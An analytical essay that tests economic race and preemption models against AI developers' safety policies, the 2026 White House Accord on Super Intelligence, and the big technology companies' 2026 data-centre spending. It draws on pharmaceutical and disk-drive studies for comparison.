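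In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other only if each soon learns that the other has sped up. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with some redactions. Reports that frequent would be enough in a slow race. But in Gan's scenario, three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so a rival could go through the most dangerous period between two reports.

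### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks that refer to competitors are particularly useful evidence because they describe how a company says it will respond to them. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments meant to keep the company in line with its stricter recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment.

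Both resemble the strategies in the experiment that copy the rival's last move. They also help choose between race models, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms could keep such a bargain, while Gan's labs would break it. If rivals verifiably adopted the stricter standards and Anthropic then followed them to its own real disadvantage, that would count against Gan's version. So far the condition hasn't been met, so Anthropic has given up little by making the promise.

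### Restraint that the models don't mention

Developers have also done things that a simple race model would not predict. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies have since built comparable filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with publicly downloadable weights, saying the model needed more safety tests, and released it in August. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

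These are real precautions, but they don't refute the race models. In most of those models, developers choose some safety, but less than would be best for all of them. A delay of a few weeks is compatible with that, and so is joint testing, which gives neither company a lead over the other. The models would be harder to defend if a developer accepted a long delay and large losses while its closest rivals did not slow down. The outcomes we have are compatible with both strong and weak race pressure, because nobody has measured how much developers lost through their restraint.

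Anthropic describes its original policy as a "forcing function" within the company, meant to make its growing staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. A single player with fixed preferences would not need a forcing function. As with Greif's clans, treating the company as one player is harmless only if disagreements inside it don't affect the outcome.

### Other reasons for taking risks

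A developer may neglect safety even if it has no competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives several reasons. A company that could never pay for the harm from a catastrophe has less to lose by risking one, because its losses stop at bankruptcy. Safety research is expensive upfront and also helps other companies, so each has a reason to leave it to the rest. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. A race for market share is another cause on Trout's list. The list is sensible, although Trout works for an AI insurance company and has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation, a form of compulsory insurance.

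Customer demand and company politics could matter as well. The explanations differ in what should make a developer more or less careful:

| Explanation | What safety effort should respond to | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race pressure | How close the nearest rival is | Test schedules before and after a rival's surprise release |
| Customer demand | What buyers want and notice | Lost sales, and more care over everyday faults than over catastrophes |
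| Weak regulation | Legal duties and the chance of punishment | One developer's conduct before and after a law takes effect |
| Limited ability to pay | Possible damages compared with the company's assets | Safety spending before and after compulsory insurance |
| Sincere belief that the danger is small | New evidence about the danger | Leaders' private estimates, recorded before the decision |
| Internal politics | Who has a say in releases | Minutes, and changes that follow departures or board votes |

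Test schedules would be better evidence than policies, because a company can change a policy without changing what it does. If a developer cut its tests short in the week after a rival's unexpected release, and had no new evidence about its own model, race pressure would be the natural explanation. But if large customers had threatened to leave that week, customer demand might also explain the decision. Records of the developer's discussions would then matter as much as the dates, as such records did for Germany's decision on submarine warfare in 1917.

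Anthropic lists California, New York and the European Union among the governments that have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. If weak regulation is the main cause of low safety effort, that effort should rise when enforcement begins, even if the race is as close as before. However, these laws mostly concern transparency, so they may improve developers' documentation without changing the race.

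These explanations can also operate together. A binding law might work because it frees each company from the fear that others will pull ahead. We would then be wrong to ask whether the race or the lack of regulation was "the" cause. Similarly, in Gan's results, the share due to the contest depends on which cause we remove first.

Offering developers a verified limit that bound all of them would be an especially revealing test. A developer that believes the danger is great, and speeds up only because of its rivals, should welcome the limit, while one that thinks the danger is small should resist it, since it would delay profits for almost no benefit. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally govern all relevant frontier developers. That favours the race explanation over indifference to the danger, but a company gives up very little by supporting a rule before anyone has proposed its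 exact terms. Anthropic's position on a specific bill that would delay its own next model would be stronger evidence.

### The White House Accord as a test

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are voluntary.

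Gan predicts that, because the accord sets no limit on speed, it will not slow the race. This is a genuine forecast, but almost every rival explanation implies the same thing. Companies that answer to impatient customers won't slow down because of an audit, nor will companies that think the danger is small. Even someone who had never heard of game theory might think an agreement that doesn't mention speed is unlikely to change it.

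Suppose we give Gan's explanation a 30% probability of being right, and think the labs are 95% likely to keep up their speed if it is right and 90% likely if it is wrong. The explanation's probability then rises to 31% if they keep up their speed and falls to 18% if they slow down. Evidence from the accord can therefore weaken the case for the model more than it can strengthen it.

Even establishing the outcome will be hard, because the forecast is about the labs' pace relative to what it would have been without the accord, which nobody can observe. Development could slow because chips or electricity ran short, or speed up because AI systems became better at research. Comparing the signatories with other developers wouldn't fully solve the problem, since those developers are watching the signatories and may adjust their own pace in response.

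The absence of any limit on speed is ambiguous too. The six companies had an opportunity to agree on a slower pace and didn't take it, perhaps because they don't feel trapped in a race. But an agreement to hold back products may also break competition law, and Gan notes that even regular meetings to set safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. In Gan's model, a binding framework wouldn't slow the labs either, unless the law also limited their pace.

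More distinctively, Gan's model implies that better safety work should make labs speed up. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept half their computing power in capability research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower danger gives them less reason to hold back, so in the model they raise that share to 61%, and the probability is 66%. Customer demand would not produce this shift, because the extra computing power comes out of what the labs use to serve customers. Leaders who already considered the danger negligible would have no reason to respond either.

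To check this, researchers would need to know how each lab divided its computing power before and after the audits began, and whether the audits improved its safety research. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. If the shift did not appear, a defender of the model could reasonably object that Gan gives labs no income from customers during the takeoff, so moving computing power away from customers costs a lab nothing. The defender would then have to add that income to the model and make a new prediction before seeing the next figures.

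## Do strategic models explain how much AI developers invest?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. That is nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). A popular explanation is that each company spends so much because the others do.

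Models of the trade-off between safety and speed don't explain much about the size of these budgets. Economists have two older kinds of model that are more relevant: patent races, in which firms decide how much to spend on being first, and preemption games, in which they decide how long to wait before committing themselves.

### Why rivals can spend too much

Gan traces the work on patent races to a 1979 paper by the economist Glenn Loury. In an invented example of the basic problem, a patent is worth $100 million to whichever firm gets it. Each research project costs $30 million and has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. If several projects succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

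| Firms with a project | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected profit of each firm | Joint profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | 75% | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | −$0.8 million | −$2.5 million |

A second firm has a 37.5% chance of getting the patent, so its project is worth $37.5 million and it joins the race. Only $25 million of that comes from the higher chance that somebody succeeds. The other $12.5 million is expected income that the first firm loses. The two firms therefore spend $60 million, although they would earn more in total if they ran one project and shared the profit.

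"Too much" here means more than the firms would choose jointly. Their customers might gain far more from the invention than the patent holder earns, in which case the second project would be worthwhile for society.

Firms in a race don't necessarily match each other's spending. Suppose a project costs $40 million, and a firm working alone expects a profit of $10 million, but a second firm would lose $2.5 million by joining. Once one firm commits, the other stays out. In Loury's model, where firms pay for their research up front, each firm spends less as more rivals join. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that each firm spends more as rivals join if firms pay for research as they do it and stop when one of them wins.

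The models also differ on whether leaders or followers try harder. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition*, the leader does more research than the follower, and both step up their efforts if the follower catches up. In Jennifer Reinganum's work, trailing firms innovate more.

### When waiting is worth nothing

Suppose an investment costs $100 million, and a year from now the firm will learn whether it is worth $160 million or $60 million, with equal chances. Investing today earns $10 million on average. Waiting earns $30 million on average, because the firm gains $60 million in the good case and keeps its money in the bad one. But if a rival may take the whole market during that year, waiting earns only $30 million times the chance that the rival doesn't. If the rival is more than two-thirds likely to take the market, the firm invests today.

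Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this reasoning to AGI. In the model, which Tan first posted in December 2025, two players each decide when to deploy. The chance that an AGI is safe after *τ* years of research is

*1 − e^(−λτ),*

where *λ* is the safety-learning rate. If *λ* is 0.14 a year, that chance is about 50% after five years and 75% after ten. The player who deploys first pays the cost of deployment and gets the prize if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

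Take a prize of 60, a deployment cost of 10 and a catastrophe that costs each player 100 (these numbers are invented too). After five years of research the expected payoffs are

- deploying first: 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30;
- coming second: −0.5 × 100 = −50.

A player who expects the rival to deploy will therefore go first, even at an expected loss. If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −480 and −500, and going first is still better by 20. The size of this loss doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

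With these numbers, going first is better than coming second whenever the prize is above 20. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 120, or above 1,020 with the larger catastrophe. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If both players had held off, five more years of research would have turned the −30 into a gain of 10.

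It is less clear that the players are forced into this. The payoff of −50 assumes that the rival deploys. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and nobody loses anything, so each player gets 0, which is better than −30. Both holding off is therefore also an equilibrium. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, on the grounds that the race has already begun. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before any race, and cooperation is stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. So the calculation explains why a player who expects a rival to deploy would rush, but we still need evidence that the players expect this.

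The model's other assumptions matter too:

- **Two identical players.** Tan expects the cancellation to survive with more players. It doesn't survive if they differ in safety. A player who thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50% has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of the catastrophe's cost. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". By the same arithmetic, a player who thinks its own AGI is the more dangerous one has a reason to hold back, and a strong one if the catastrophe is large.
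- **A learning rate fixed from outside.** Players can't make safety research go faster by paying for it. Tan leaves that to a companion paper.
- **Second place is worth nothing.** Tan's equations allow the runner-up a share. In the example above, a share of more than a third would make coming second the better option.
- **A fixed cost of deployment.** The players choose when to deploy, not how much to spend. To get from this model to a budget for data centres, one would have to add an assumption about how spending changes the date.

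Tan says the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of disaster, and finds this consistent with the model. The acceleration is equally consistent with decision-makers having heard the warnings and not believed them.

Rivalry doesn't always destroy the value of waiting, either. Tan cites Weeds (2002), who found that when the technology is risky enough, two firms may both hold back for a time before they race.

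### Did drug companies race?

Economics teachers often introduce patent races with the example of two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule. Plenty of evidence seems to support this picture. Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, and by the mid-1990s there were at least a dozen similar drugs, most of which seemed to differ little in their effects.

Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing To Invest?* (1994) checked whether drug companies' research spending looked like a race. It used confidential figures covering more than 17 years from ten large manufacturers, five American and five European, that together accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The figures showed spending on each narrow research programme, such as one class of antidepressants. This detail matters because two firms could have equal total budgets without competing in any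 programme.

Cockburn explains the test in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999), a chapter in an Office of Health Economics volume. When someone finds gold in the Klondike, people rush there, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works the same way, firms should invest heavily in the same programmes at the same time, and one firm's success should reduce the others' chances.

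Firms might also invest at the same time because they had all read the same scientific paper, rather than because they were racing each other. To separate the two explanations, Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated them as news that could prompt the whole industry to invest. They also controlled for demand.

The best predictor of what a firm spent on a programme was what it had spent the year before. Its sales in that class of drugs had a small effect. The correlation with rivals' spending was very weak, and it didn't hold up once the researchers controlled for scientific opportunity. They also found no correlation between year-to-year changes in a firm's spending and in its rivals' spending.

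Companies benefited from their rivals' success. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2% more productive, probably because companies learned from each other's results. If so, a dozen similar research programmes may be less wasteful than they look.

These findings are strong evidence against the simple story in which one firm speeds up and the others must follow. They are much weaker evidence against strategic models in general, as Cockburn and Henderson say, because some such model fits almost any pattern of spending. Cockburn gives the example of a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent. The opponent can respond to every sprint, so it makes sense for the runner behind to give up. Firms in such a contest are acting strategically, but their spending wouldn't move together. The study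 also covered only ten firms, and only the search for new drugs, not the clinical trials that follow.

### Did disk-drive makers race?

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied disk drive manufacturing, where racing should be easier to detect. After controlling for technological opportunity, limits on finance and the turnover of firms, he found that firms behind the leader innovated more.

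This is one of the better results for a race model in any industry. It supports Reinganum's prediction over Grossman and Shapiro's, beyond showing that rivalry matters. Lerner also found a weaker effect among firms that made drives for their own use and at times when many firms were entering, two conditions in which strategy should matter less. A laggard that innovated only because copying is easy would have had no particular reason to innovate less in those conditions.

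A firm in front might also be slow because its new product takes sales from its old one. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure how much this mattered when the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, a switch that established firms made more slowly than newcomers. He built a model in three steps, using data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. He estimated how readily customers substituted one size for the other, worked out how profits depended on the number of competitors, and then found the innovation costs that made the firms' actual decisions most likely. He could then simulate what firms would have done if they had ignored one motive at a time.

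Established firms had a strong motive to preempt their rivals, and innovation cost them less than it cost newcomers, but they still delayed. The loss of sales on old drives explains at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers. So a real motive to get in first can be outweighed by an ordinary commercial motive to wait.

Igami's numbers are better grounded than most in the literature on races, but he assumed that firms played the equilibrium of his game. If they didn't, the costs he inferred from their decisions are wrong, and so is the 51% figure.

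### What the companies spend and what they say

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the plans that the four companies gave investors for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

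They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. By Fitzgerald's figures, they spent roughly $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly $250 billion in all of 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports up to $88 billion more for SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

Executives have said openly that they would rather spend too much than too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He argued that the equipment lasts for years and that Alphabet could find other uses for it. That would be a good reason to build even without a competitor, so his remark doesn't prove there is a race, though people often quote it as proof. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closer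 to a race model in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to build too slowly and be out of position when superintelligence arrived.

By October 2026 Amazon's management was calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and expected its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's presentations.

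Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported its quarterly spending, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value on Friday 30 October, partly because of the spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.

We can't yet say whether the companies kept investing regardless of Friday's fall, because they announced their latest plans before it, with their quarterly results. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that week that they would keep spending, and early hints for 2027 pointed to even larger budgets. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Two weeks later, *Smaller AI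 Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke 2026) reported that Wall Street analysts were trimming their forecasts, but those are not the companies' plans. The next quarterly results will be more informative.

### Four explanations without a race

**Expected demand** has the most direct evidence. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong growth in their cloud businesses alongside the higher spending (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Thoelcke reports that companies that rent out AI chips also said they had customers lined up for years.

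Demand and racing are hard to separate here, though, because some of the biggest customers for cloud computing are AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic rents more computing power from Amazon because it is afraid of falling behind OpenAI, Amazon would be building data centres to meet ordinary customer demand, but the race would have caused that demand.

**Easy finance** might let companies spend more than they otherwise would. Over the twelve months to September the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta the figure for the latest quarter was negative. The spending itself caused much of that drop, so the drop doesn't show that money was scarce, but these three companies kept spending after they had used up the cash from their operations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth,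 Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes some of Microsoft's rivals turning more heavily to capital markets. If easy finance drives the spending, the spending should fall when lenders start charging more.

**The falling cost of capability** could raise or lower spending. Meta told investors that its personal agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year. If each task took a tenth of the computing power and people used Muse 20 times as much, Meta would need twice as much computing power as before. With only five times the use, it would need half as much.

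**Shared optimism** is the hardest explanation to rule out. Executives read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and talk to the same suppliers. If they all became more hopeful about AI between January and July 2026, they would all have raised their planned investment, as they did, even without reacting to one another. Cockburn and Henderson tried to solve this problem with their list of highly cited papers.

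### Does a rival's announcement change anything?

A strategic model should differ from all of these in one respect. When a competitor announces a bigger budget but demand, borrowing costs and technology haven't changed, a company has a reason to change its own plans only if it is in a race.

The effect of rivalry is hard to isolate because an investment announcement also gives competitors information. Suppose Microsoft adds $20 billion to its plan and Alphabet then adds $10 billion. Alphabet may be afraid of falling behind, or it may have concluded that Microsoft knows something about future demand, and its accounts would look the same either way.

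Researchers need a change in one company's plans from which the others learn nothing about the market. Microsoft's late deliveries are a fair candidate, because a supplier's delay has little to do with how many people want AI. But customers whom Microsoft can't serve may go to Amazon, which would raise Amazon's demand. It would therefore help to look separately at the computing power that companies use to train new models, since extra customers are a reason to build more capacity for serving them, but not to train a bigger model. If other developers changed their training budgets after a rival's purely logistical delay, the change would be hard to explain without strategy. A $5 billion delay is probably too small to produce a visible effect, since it is less than 3% of Microsoft's plan for the year.

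Capital spending is also slow to reflect new decisions. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, so what it pays for in any one quarter depends largely on contracts it signed earlier. Drug companies' budgets also changed little from year to year, so any reaction to a rival would have been hard to see in them. New contracts signed in the weeks after an announcement would be a better measure.

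A researcher who does this has to say in advance which race model they are testing. If Alphabet spends more after Microsoft's announcement, that fits Lee and Wilde's model; if it spends less, that fits Loury's; and if only the companies that are behind respond, that fits Reinganum's. A researcher who chooses the model after seeing the results could count any of these responses as evidence of a race.

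Gan's figure for the strength of the contest between AI labs can't help here, because Gan fitted it to an assumed research share. Igami's method could in principle do better, but there are far fewer AI companies and years of data than he had for disk drives, and the companies don't publish how they divide their computing power.

### Which hypotheses have support?

In Alexandrova's terms, a race model is an open formula until someone specifies the company, decision and rival it is about. Some hypotheses about AI investment are specific enough to judge.

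*In 2026, demand from cloud customers caused Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft to build more data centres.* This claim has reasonable support, because there is evidence of the demand independent of the spending, and the companies say they are building to meet it. However, they have an interest in telling worried investors that customers are waiting. Nobody has shown how much of the increase in building demand explains.

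*Fear of being late to superintelligence caused Meta to spend more than it expected to earn back from its existing products.* This hypothesis has some support. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so demand from cloud customers explains its budget less convincingly than it explains Amazon's, and Zuckerberg described the fear months before Meta published its plan for 2026. But fear of being late isn't quite the same as fear of being beaten by a rival, since he might have wanted to build early even if no other company had been trying. We could tell which fear it was from an internal forecast that compared Meta's profits with and without a rival arriving first.

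The more general claims are still templates for causal hypotheses. "A rival's announcement causes a developer to invest more" doesn't specify which rival or which developer, and for AI companies the existing figures don't show whether investment rose because of a rival's announcement or because the companies were optimistic for the same reasons. Testing "Fear of coming second causes a developer to deploy at an expected loss" would require knowing what the developer thought its chances were on the day it decided to deploy.

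The claim that a race is making AI companies spend too much is further from being tested than either of the previous two. The four companies may well lose money on some of their data centres, but so would companies that had simply overestimated demand. In the patent example, the firms ran two projects when they would have chosen one together, and the difference was the waste. To measure waste in AI, someone would have to work out what the companies would have built if they had planned jointly with what they knew at the time.
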